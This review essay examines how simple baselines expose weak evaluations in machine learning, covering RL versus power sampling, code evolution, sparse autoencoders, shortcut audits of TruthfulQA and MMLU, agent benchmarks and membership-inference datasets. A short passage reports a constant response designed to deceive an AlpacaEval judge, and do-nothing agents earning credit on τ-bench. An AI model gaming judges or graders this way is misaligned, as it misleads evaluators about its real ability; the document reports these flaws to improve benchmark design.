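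Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or mostly brings out existing ones, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). One baseline in this debate, from a 2025 paper by Karan and Du, needs no training. It samples responses from the starting model after raising each response's probability to a power *α* and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If a model gives two responses probabilities of 60% and 40%, setting *α* = 4 raises the first to 0.6⁴/(0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴), or 84%. This favours responses that were already likely. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the method performed nearly as well as reinforcement learning, and later work recovered most of the benefit by generating several responses and keeping the best. MATH-500 is one of the tests on which random rewards had seemed to help, so the comparison would be more convincing on new problems.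 The sampling method also takes extra computing power for every question, whereas a trained model can answer directly.

### Searching for programs

Giving the starting model more attempts is also a strong baseline for code evolution, in which a system shows a language model earlier programs, asks for better ones, scores the results and repeats. AlphaEvolve, the best-known system, used code evolution to improve several mathematical bounds. Many such systems need thousands of lines of code, with elaborate rules for choosing which programs to build on.

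Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested two much simpler methods. Random sampling gives the model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling generates a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran successfully and asks for another batch, repeating this for a few rounds. Neither method favours programs with better scores when generating new ones. Random sampling has no settings of its own and sequential sampling has three, while ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, has tens.

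On nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, each method could spend $20 per problem on the same family of language models. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems and random sampling did so on four. These are five of the nine:

| Problem | Better result | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
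| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because of the cost, so luck could explain some of these results. AlphaEvolve's results are not directly comparable, since its budget is unknown and probably much larger, and it received more expert guidance. Still, its lead on the kissing number, the maximum number of equal spheres that can touch a central one of the same size, is too large to dismiss.

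Gideoni and colleagues also investigated why such different methods did about equally well. How a person states the problem seems to matter more than the search. All the methods, including AlphaEvolve, improved the bound in the uncertainty inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers restated the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482. This change lowered the bound almost 20 times as much as the original search had, and neither baseline needed a cleverer algorithm to benefit.

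Hints in the prompt can have a similar effect. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing suggests mixing circle sizes and placing circles at the corners. The system found its best published bound in all three runs with these hints, and in one of three without them. Three runs per prompt are too few to be sure the hints helped, since four successes in six runs would split this way one time in five even if the prompt made no difference. But when a paper's own system gets an expert's prompt and a rival gets a plain one, the comparison can't show how much the system contributed.

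In another test, the methods designed scaffolds (fixed sequences of language-model calls) for solving AIME problems. The search scored each candidate on only three runs and kept the highest scorer, which tended to be a lucky one, as with hyperparameters. On separate test problems, a simple majority vote among several answers beat every scaffold found by automatic search. After ten runs of each selected scaffold, the estimated probability that ShinkaEvolve's scaffold was better than the one from random sampling was 0.49. At least one of the two baselines also matched or beat the specialised systems in the remaining areas, machine-learning competitions and rules for solving optimization problems.

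### Sparse autoencoders

The methods compared so far all have the same goal. For sparse autoencoders, researchers disagree about whether comparisons with baselines use the right task.

A language model internally represents each token it reads as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder converts this list into a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero. It learns from unlabelled text to reconstruct the original activations from as few non-zero entries as possible. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, will stand for one recognisable concept, such as baseball. Another language model then writes a short description of each feature based on the texts that activate it. If the descriptions are right, people could use the features to see what a model is representing or to change its behaviour.

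Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both uses on two versions of Gemma 2, an open language model, with 500 concepts for each of four layers. They took the concepts from the descriptions of the autoencoders' own features. For most methods they supplied 144 training texts per concept, half of which contained it. One simple baseline, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it:

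*w* = mean activations with the concept − mean activations without it

It detects the concept in a new text by measuring how far the activations point in the direction *w*. It steers the model towards the concept by adding a multiple of *w* to the activations while the model writes.

In the steering test, a language model gave each response three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0. The detection test used ROC-AUC.

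| Method | Detection (0.5 = guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe (logistic regression on activations) | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

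The autoencoders' poor detection score is due more to the automatic descriptions of their features than to the features themselves. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled texts to pick the best feature for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that the descriptions often focus on particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

The word counter, which doesn't use the model's internal activity, got almost the same score. A language model had written the test texts, and a program could often recognise a concept from telltale words. This part of the benchmark therefore can't show much about which method best reads a model's internal activity. The steering results are harder to dismiss, because prompting scored more than five times as high as the autoencoders, and using labelled texts to choose the autoencoders' features didn't help.

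In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied that better feature selection can improve steering. They matched autoencoder features with the tags users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on a sports question. They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each. On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though still below prompting.

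This result does not establish a tie with LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun LoRA on their new concepts, and it might have scored higher on them than on the original ones. Prompting did, probably because a tag is simpler to understand than an automatic description. Keeping only the best matches also favours the autoencoder, since a user who needs a particular concept cannot choose only from those that work. Still, the features nearly matched prompting on the grade for including the concept, so the remaining gap must come mainly from less fluent or less relevant responses. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as a form of controlled damage to the model.

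Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test of detection alone in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 two-class tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on a front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They trained five standard classifiers, including logistic regression and XGBoost, on the model's ordinary activations and tried ten settings for each. The autoencoder's classifier was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes.

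Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether a researcher would benefit from having the autoencoder available alongside the five baselines. For each task they picked the method with the best validation score, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines plus the autoencoder, and compared the test scores of the two picks. With plenty of training data, the autoencoder had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding it slightly lowered the average test score. It gave no consistent benefit when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons, logistic regression did better than the autoencoder when some training labels were wrong or the test texts differed from the training texts. For instance, one autoencoder feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (ROC-AUC 0.99) but poorly after translation into French (0.64).

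The study also shows how a moderately strong baseline can mislead. The initial tests used only the activations at the last token of each text, and the autoencoder beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. When Kantamneni and colleagues let it use its strongest response anywhere in the text, that figure rose to 19.6%. They then improved the baselines in a comparable way, with a classifier that learns how much weight to give each token, and the figure fell to 8.7%.

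Supporters of autoencoders can fairly object that all these tests use concepts chosen in advance. Difference-in-means and logistic regression need labelled examples of the concept, while an autoencoder can find concepts that nobody has thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues found an example in CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One autoencoder feature responded to plainly ungrammatical sentences that CoLA labelled as grammatical. Logistic regression later turned up many of the same mistakes, so finding them did not require an autoencoder. But on the mislabelled sentences, the feature was considerably more accurate than the regression, perhaps because the regression had learned from the faulty labels.

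Jørgensen and Hansen make a related case for steering as a research tool. If strengthening a feature makes the model write about baseball, that is better evidence for the label "baseball" than the feature's appearance in baseball texts. Prompting cannot provide this check, however well it controls the model. The baselines therefore refute the claim that current autoencoders are the best way to detect or insert a known concept, but leave the autoencoders' value for discovery largely untested. A suitable benchmark would measure how quickly researchers using each tool found an unexpected fact hidden in a model.

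### Equal preparation for every model

Jørgensen and Hansen also call prompting an unfair baseline because developers had already trained the model to follow prompts. The same problem affects comparisons between language models, since one may have been trained on far more questions of the benchmark's kind than another. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from contamination. A developer can train a model on many multiple-choice science questions without leaking the test or doing anything wrong, but the model's score then no longer shows whether it is better in general or only better prepared for the test.

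In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) dealt with this by fine-tuning 61 models on the training portion of each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. They used validation scores to choose among three learning rates, and evaluated 1,464 fine-tuned models in total.

If differences in practice had been distorting the rankings, equal practice should make different benchmarks agree more. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and the average Kendall's tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks put 88% of model pairs in the same order on average, up from 76%. The average tau for NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, had been an outlier at 0.23 and rose to 0.74.

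Fine-tuning could have created this agreement by making the models more alike. To check, Zhang and colleagues ranked the base models by how well they predicted ordinary text before any fine-tuning. This ranking agreed well with the later benchmark rankings (average tau 0.78), which suggests that fine-tuning revealed existing differences between the models. For models already trained to follow instructions, the average tau was only 0.51.

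Some of the agreement may come from the choice of models and benchmarks. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and it is easier to rank a tiny model against a large one than against a close rival. After fine-tuning, one underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and that factor rose with the computing power used for training. The researchers also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. Neither choice explains the rise in agreement on the remaining benchmarks, where the same models were tested both ways, but the gain might be smaller among today's leading models.

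The method measures how well a model performs after extra training, which matters to someone who plans to adapt it to a special task. LM-Harmony, a public leaderboard, now ranks models this way. Someone who will use a model as it comes should look at its score without extra training, as reported on an ordinary leaderboard. The method can't always be used, because many benchmarks lack training data and some companies don't let outsiders fine-tune their models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) offers a partial solution, a form of reinforcement learning that prepares each model without a separate training set. It made the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, much more similar and was more stable than ordinary fine-tuning on a reasoning test, but it still requires permission to change the model.

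## Baselines denied the information a task should need

Most of the baselines discussed so far had the same information as the methods they were compared with. A withheld-input baseline has less, because its purpose is to test the dataset. If it still scores well above chance, the dataset does not always require the missing information.

In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on only the hypotheses from SNLI's sentence pairs, and it chose the correct label out of three about 67% of the time. Poliak and colleagues extended the test to ten language-inference datasets that same year.

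A program can beat chance in such a test by learning a pattern in the dataset, for example that the correct answer is usually longer. It can also use outside knowledge, such as the typical height of a refrigerator. A designer can remove a pattern by rebalancing the answers, but may have to ask different questions to rule out outside knowledge. In both cases, the test shows that a shortcut is available, but not whether models use it when they have the full input. Whether they do became the main point of dispute over TruthfulQA.

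### TruthfulQA without the questions

TruthfulQA, introduced in 2021, measures whether language models repeat common misconceptions. In its original multiple-choice form, each of 817 questions has one correct answer and several wrong ones. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), the AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, showed that simple rules could in theory pick the correct answer 79.6% of the time without using the question.

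The rules compare the answers with one another. For example, a question about the real subject of the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" lists both smoking weed and smoking marijuana as answers. They mean the same thing, so neither can be the only correct answer. Another rule picks the odd one out, such as the one harmless outcome in a list of disasters. On the 256 questions in the analysis, random guessing would score 22.4%. The rules' score of 79.6% assumes that nobody makes a mistake in applying them, and it is slightly too high because of an error in the original labelling. A program that used a language model to apply the rules scored 66.6%.

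Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) replied for the benchmark's developers in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. They explained that TruthfulQA included the paraphrases because it began as a test of free-form answers, where graders need many acceptable wordings. Their new version pairs one true answer with one false answer, similar in format and length where possible.

They also argued that models had probably not exploited the flaw. If the extra options had contained useful hints, capable models should have scored higher with them, but nearly all models scored higher on the two-option version. This argument is weaker than it sounds because guessing gets 50% with two options and less with more options. A model that scores 80% on the new version is 60% of the way from chance to a perfect score, while one that scores 75% on the old version is 68% of the way. A model could therefore have benefited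 from the hints and still scored lower on the old version. The close relationship between models' results on the two versions is better evidence that they had not exploited the flaw.

The new version also had shortcuts. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) described each of the version's 1,580 answers with six numbers that cover negation, hedging, length and variety of words. A logistic regression given only these numbers, and not the questions, correctly classified 68.9% of the answers as true or false. Negation mattered most. According to the paper's project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones.

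This pattern could come from the subject matter as well as from careless writing. Many of the questions concern misconceptions, so "no" is often the truthful reply. But a model that habitually says "no" would still get credit for truthfulness.

Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs of answers that contributed most to the pattern. They gave each pair a score:

pair score = sum of |weight| × |gap|, over features on which the pair follows the overall pattern

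The gap is the difference between the true and false answers on a feature, and the weight measures how much the classifier relies on that feature. True answers contain more negations overall, so a pair gets a high score if its true answer has two negations and its false answer has none. If the negations are in the false answer instead, that feature adds nothing to the score. The program removes the highest-scoring pair, retrains the classifier and repeats until the ROC-AUC is no higher than 0.53. It then restores any pair that does not push the ROC-AUC back above 0.53.

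The smaller set keeps 476 of the 790 pairs, and the ROC-AUC falls from 0.715 to 0.528. The ranking of 14 language models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.915), so the smaller set is a practical replacement. The stable ranking also suggests that these six cues had little influence on the original ranking.

The cues matter more when researchers train on the benchmark. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on TruthfulQA and tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the cues typical of true ones. A classifier built from the language model Llama-3.2-3B was right 26.7% of the time, much worse than guessing. Training on the smaller set raised its accuracy to 45.0%.

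HaluEval QA, a test of whether models can recognise invented answers, has a larger problem. A classifier using the same six numbers achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.973, and the invented answers average 11.2 words while the accurate ones average 2.3. A later benchmark, HaluBench, copied 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA and so has the same problem.

### Answer choices without the question

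Larger models can find patterns that six numbers don't capture. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct option from the answer choices alone. If a benchmark had no training data, they trained the model on half of the test questions and tested it on the other half.

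| Benchmark | Chance | Score from the choices alone |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag (how everyday scenes continue) | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

Wrong answers written by a language model seem to make questions easier to answer from the choices alone. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to increase the number of options from four to ten, which should have made guessing harder. The chance-corrected score from the choices alone is 0.19 on MMLU and 0.34 on MMLU-Pro.

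These figures measure how much a model can learn from the choices when trained to do so. Without that training, the same model got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the choices alone. Chandak and colleagues also note that a model given the question may not use the shortcut.

GoldenSwag shows how hard such shortcuts are to remove. Its developers selected its items from an older benchmark, HellaSwag, partly because models prompted without the question did worse on them. But after training, Qwen3-4B scored higher on GoldenSwag (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%).

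*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested this kind of filtering on 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examinations for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 received only the options, in eight random orders. It scored 38.3% overall and was right all eight times on 1,419 questions, where chance would give fewer than one. Ovcharov discarded every question that Haiku got right at least five times, which left 8,128. Haiku scored 20.4% on those, slightly below chance. But GPT-5.6, a stronger model not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same set from the options alone, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%.

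A habit of choosing one position can look like the same problem. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the filtered set, which seems to be above chance. But it answered A 92% of the time, and A is correct for 29.0% of the questions. The score that a habit alone would earn is:

expected score = sum of (share of answers in a position × share of correct answers in that position)

Llama would score about 29% from its answering habit alone, so there is no evidence that it used the content of the options. GPT-5.6 spread its answers almost evenly, so it would score only 25.0% from its habit.

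GPT-5.6 might have memorised the questions, which had been public since July 2024. To check, Ovcharov hid one wrong option per question and asked models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close to the original wording in 8.6% of cases, so it had probably encountered some of the material. However, without the question, it did no better on those items than on the rest.

Legal knowledge is a more likely explanation. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is to carry out "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one changes "minor" to "various". Someone who knows the civil code could recognise the real rule without seeing the question. Such a score is partly evidence of legal knowledge, which the examination is meant to test, but it does not show that a model can apply the law to the question. When given the questions, GPT-5.6 scored about 96%.

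The format of the options can prevent models from answering without the question. In LEXam, another legal benchmark, the options in Ovcharov's test were references such as "i and iii" to statements in the question. These references mean nothing without the question, and models that saw only the options scored at chance. Rewriting the wrong options in the Ukrainian examination worked less well. It lowered the score without questions to 16.8%, which is below chance, so a model could learn to do better by avoiding the options that look most plausible.

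Chandak and colleagues recommend removing the options, having the model write its own answer, and using a second model to check whether that answer means the same as the reference answer. They compared this method with a reliable automatic check on mathematics problems, scoring agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and about 0 is no better than chance. Even a small checking model scored 0.97, while multiple-choice grading scored 0.26, mostly because it gave credit to models that could pick the right answer but not produce it. The method works only if the question is specific enough to have one correct answer without the options.

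### Removing the images

Designers of benchmarks about images and videos have long checked how well models do without them. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, argue that this check misses patterns that a model could learn. Most of these benchmarks come with only test data, so the researchers propose that designers train a model on part of the test set before release, as follows:

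1. Remove the images or videos, but keep the questions and answer options.
2. Divide the questions at random into five parts.
3. Train a text-only language model on four parts, including the correct answers, and score it on the fifth.
4. Repeat the training from the start until each part has served once as the test.
5. Average the results and subtract the score that the same model gets without training.

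This is five-fold cross-validation, and it ensures that the model never trains on the question it is answering. The untrained score reflects what the model already knows, and the gain shows how much it learned from patterns in the benchmark. Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B:

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on the other parts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and distance in videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
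| CV-Bench (objects and depth in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar (chosen to require images) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME (general video questions) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

Programs generated many of the questions in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench from templates, which left strong patterns in the answers. More than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2". Books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 CV-Bench questions that ask which object is closer and include books.

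MMMU has a different weakness. Training barely helped, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, apparently by using its knowledge of the subjects, which rebalancing the answers would not prevent.

To address the objection that models under evaluation do not normally train on test answers, Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates and different scenes. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. A developer could easily have taken the 20.4-point gain as progress in spatial understanding, even though text patterns alone were enough for a gain almost as large.

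They then wrote filters that removed 54% of VSI-Bench's questions, mainly the predictable ones. The trained model's score fell from 57.1 to 48.7 with videos and from 44.7 to 32.0 without them. The gap, which is the part of the score that depends on watching the video, widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4. But the filters also changed the mix of questions, cutting 85.7% of one category and 2.3% of another, so scores on the old and new versions are not comparable.

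A small gain does not prove that a benchmark is sound. A stronger text model might find more patterns, and a test without images cannot detect shortcuts in the images themselves. For example, a text-only audit would have missed the chest drains in the X-rays of collapsed lungs.

### Doing nothing and always giving the same answer

Agent benchmarks test whether a language model can complete tasks with tools, such as changing an airline booking. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that returns empty responses and takes no action. This agent succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks in a benchmark called τ-bench, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

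τ-bench deliberately makes 38% of these tasks impossible, for example by asking for a change to a ticket that does not allow changes. An agent should look up the rule and refuse. The scoring program checks the final state of the booking database, which should be unchanged after an impossible task, so an agent that does nothing gets the same credit as one that refuses for the right reason.

This makes the 35% hard to interpret. The GPT-4o agent could have completed anywhere from 0% of the possible tasks, if all its successes were on impossible ones, to 56% (35 of every 62), if none were. Separate scores for possible and impossible tasks would show how many of each it completed. Only 6% of the benchmark's retail tasks are impossible, so doing nothing scores much lower there.

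Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem in WebArena, which tests how well agents use websites and has a language model grade some of the answers. On tasks with no valid answer, the grader accepted an empty reply as correct. They estimate that this and other grading problems inflated WebArena's scores by 1.4 to 5.2%. They also used their findings to write a checklist for designers of agent benchmarks.

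Automatic judges of writing can also give high scores to responses that ignore the task. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a program that gave the same irrelevant response to every instruction. It achieved an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model picks the better of two responses. They designed the response to deceive the judge, so the result is evidence of a weakness in the scoring, not of inflated scores for ordinary models.

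### Detecting training data without the model

Some researchers develop methods to detect whether a language model was trained on a particular text, which could help settle copyright disputes or reveal leaked test questions. To evaluate a detector, they need texts the model was trained on and similar texts it was not. Companies often keep their training data secret, so researchers commonly use old texts for the first group and texts from after the model's training for the second.

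Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested eight such datasets with baselines that have no access to the model. The baselines use only the texts, so they cannot detect anything about what the model learned. Yet they beat the best published detector on every dataset. These are five of the eight:

| Dataset | Measure | Best detector | Baseline without the model |
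|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia) | Training texts found, at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg (books) | Training texts found, at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | Training texts found, at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Research papers from adjacent months | Training texts found, at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| BookMIA (books) | ROC-AUC | 88.0% | 91.4% |

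WikiMIA's training texts come from before 2017 and its other texts from after 2023. Looking for dates in the text identified 52.3% of the training texts, more than the best detector did, and a classifier that counted words did better still. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, reports that the words most useful to a similar classifier were mainly years.

Bringing the dates closer together reduces the problem but does not remove it. In the dataset of research papers, the two groups come from February and March 2023. GPT-4 came out that March, and its name was about 25 times as common in the March papers. On this dataset, the baseline and the best detector both found little more than the 1% that guessing would find.

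Groups can also differ in how they were collected. In LAION-MI, the captions in one group were machine-translated into English. After an attempt to match the groups, the captions were similar on average, but some were still easy to identify from unusual words or stray Russian letters.

The blind baselines show only that the detectors could be succeeding on these datasets by recognising dates alone. Control experiments provide more direct evidence. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) compared older Wikipedia articles held back from training with articles written after 2023. The model had trained on neither group, so a working detector should have found no difference, but the detectors separated them. *WildTrace* (2026) found that detectors also separated mathematics texts from texts on other subjects, although the model had trained on neither.

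Das and colleagues recommend using models whose developers published the training data and held out a random part of it from training. The held-out texts should then differ from the training texts only in that the model did not train on them. Even a random split can fail if the data contains near-copies. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that one earlier benchmark, MIMIR, kept a text in the untrained group even if up to 80% of its 13-word sequences also appeared in the training data. Flagging such a text would be partly correct but counted as an error, which can lower a good detector's score.

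### Easy deepfakes or good features

A related audit keeps the input but simplifies the model. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether detecting AI-generated videos requires specialised detectors. They trained a ridge classifier, a linear model that penalises large weights, on fixed features from V-JEPA2, a network pretrained on ordinary videos. The training data were real videos and fakes from a single generator, Open-Sora. On AIGVDBench, which includes fakes from 31 generators, the classifier reached an average ROC-AUC of 88.51, compared with 89.82 for the best published detector.

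| Benchmark | Measure | Linear classifier on fixed features | Best specialised detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGVDBench (video) | ROC-AUC, higher is better | 88.51 | 89.82 |
| Celeb-DF++ (faces) | ROC-AUC, higher is better | 79.72 | 83.0 |
| ASVspoof 2019 (speech) | Error rate, lower is better | 4.78% | 4.04% |

Pagon and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mostly reward a general understanding of video, images or sound, not the ability to find traces of forgery, and are therefore unlikely to represent realistic threats.

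The second conclusion does not follow from the scores alone. The classifier is simple, but it uses features from V-JEPA2, a large network. The features that help V-JEPA2 represent natural motion might also expose unnatural motion in any fake. In that case, the classifier could score well because the features are good, even if the benchmark is realistic. A text-only model that answers questions about videos is different, because its answers cannot depend on the videos, however good the model is.

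Early layers of the networks tend to represent simple visual details, and later ones more complex content. On the video benchmark, the ridge classifier scored only 65.10 with features from the first layer and did best with layer 22. This suggests that crude differences, such as colour or sharpness, are not enough to separate real videos from fake ones, which supports the explanation that the features are good. On the face benchmark, layer 6 gave the best result, and by layer 11 the same kind of classifier was no better than guessing, so simple traces of the generation process may matter more there. In both cases, Pagon and colleagues report the layer with the best test score, so luck may have contributed to the small gaps.

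Scores for individual generators also varied widely. The video classifier scored 99.98 on two generators absent from its training data, but only 63.00 on Wan, 66.00 on Pika and 69.60 on Luma. Fakes tended to be easier to detect if their features resembled those of the training fakes, so part of the benchmark may add little new difficulty. This explanation is partly circular, because the researchers measured resemblance using the classifier's own features.

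Deepfake-Eval-2024, which Pagon and colleagues cite, gives more reason to doubt that the benchmarks are realistic. Open-source detectors did far worse on this collection of fakes that had circulated online than on standard tests. Running the simple classifier on the collection would help to show whether the standard benchmarks are too easy. If it did well, the features would deserve the credit, and if it failed too, the benchmarks would look too easy. The audit already establishes a narrower finding, that the best specialised detector adds on average little more than one point on AIGVDBench. A new detector should have to show its advantage on the hard generators.

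### Properties that mislead evaluation

A withheld-input baseline can give a false alarm if one class is much more common than the others. The six-number classifier that Namjoo and colleagues used was highly accurate on the science question set OpenBookQA, but always giving the most common label would have done about as well. Audit results therefore need to be compared with those of a trivial predictor, as Finley's tornado forecasts did. The table matches each misleading property with a baseline that can reveal it and a possible repair.

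| Property | Example | Baseline that reveals it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer patterns | More than half of VSI-Bench's counting answers are "2" | A model trained on the questions or answer choices alone | Rebalance or rewrite the items, then repeat the audit with a stronger model |
| Class imbalance | No tornado followed 98.2% of Finley's forecasts | Always giving the most common answer | Balance the classes or correct the score for chance |
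| Date shift | WikiMIA's two groups of texts are at least six years apart | A classifier that uses only dates or word counts | Draw both groups at random from the same period |
| Duplicates | Over half of the connections in many network-traffic datasets are copies | Copying the label of the most similar training example | Remove near-copies, or keep related items on the same side of the split |
| Source traces | Machine translation produced one group of captions in LAION-MI | A classifier that uses only words or characters | Collect and process both groups in the same way |
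| Lenient scoring | Doing nothing succeeds on 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks | An agent that does nothing, or a constant answer | Require evidence of the necessary steps, and score impossible tasks separately |

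## How often published papers lack an adequate baseline

Researchers who rerun baselines usually start with papers or fields they already doubt, so their results cannot show how common weak baselines are. A survey gives a better estimate, because its authors choose papers by a stated rule and ask the same questions about each one. Some surveys count papers that left out a certain kind of baseline, while others count papers whose baseline was too weak, which takes more expertise to judge.

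### Missing baselines

An early survey looked at papers from 2017. Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018), in *NIPS*, screened 679 abstracts from that year's NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and kept papers that proposed a new method for learning from labelled examples. Two of the three reviewers read each paper, and the third joined in if they disagreed. They reached a verdict on 121 papers:

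| What the paper reported | Papers |
|---|---|
| An uninformed baseline, such as random guessing | 11 of 121 (9%) |
| A state-of-the-art baseline | 66 of 121 (55%) |
| Confidence intervals | 39 of 121 (32%) |
| A formal statistical comparison | 4 of 120 (3%) |

Király and colleagues call the first result very troubling, because a method can beat the others it is compared with and still be worse than guessing. But if all classes are equally common, readers can work out for themselves what guessing would score. Omitting that score matters more when some classes are rare, as tornadoes were in Finley's data, or when the score is an error with no obvious worst value.

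The 55% is less certain, because the reviewers often disagreed about what counted as a state-of-the-art baseline. Their agreement was measured with the kappa statistic, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The three pairs of reviewers scored 0.32, 0.39 and 0.67 on this question, compared with 0.61 to 0.72 on whether a paper had confidence intervals. Some reviewers accepted a familiar method as state of the art even if the paper never justified the choice, while others were stricter. About 70% of the papers without a state-of-the-art baseline did include what the reviewers considered a reasonable alternative.

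The Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how each risk factor multiplies the rate of death, is a well-established baseline for predicting how long patients will survive. *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer* (O'Donnell, Cronin and colleagues, 2025) covered 196 studies published between 2007 and early 2023. Only 104 (53%) compared machine learning with a traditional statistical method or an established model. A quarter tested one machine-learning model and compared it with nothing. The review was meant to find out whether machine learning predicts cancer survival better than older methods, but only 39 of the 196 studies were comparable enough to help, partly because baselines were missing and partly because outcomes and metrics differed.

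In feature selection, the obvious baseline is to keep every column of the dataset. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* covers 28 papers from 1994 to 2025, and only six (21%) reported that baseline. In those six papers, the new methods beat all the competing methods chosen for comparison on an average of 85% of the datasets, but beat the full set of columns on only 74%. The survey's conclusion that most new methods cannot beat the full set is too strong, given that 74% average. The sample is also small and hand-picked.

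The same survey found that new methods won less often in papers with more baselines. Papers from before 2010 averaged 2.6 baselines, and the new methods won on every dataset. Papers from the 2020s averaged 7.7, and the new methods won on 68.5% of datasets. Part of the drop is automatic, because a win means beating every baseline. A method no better than its rivals would win one time in four against three baselines and one time in nine against eight. Researchers with few baselines may also have picked ones that were easy to beat, and improving on existing methods may have become harder as the field matured.

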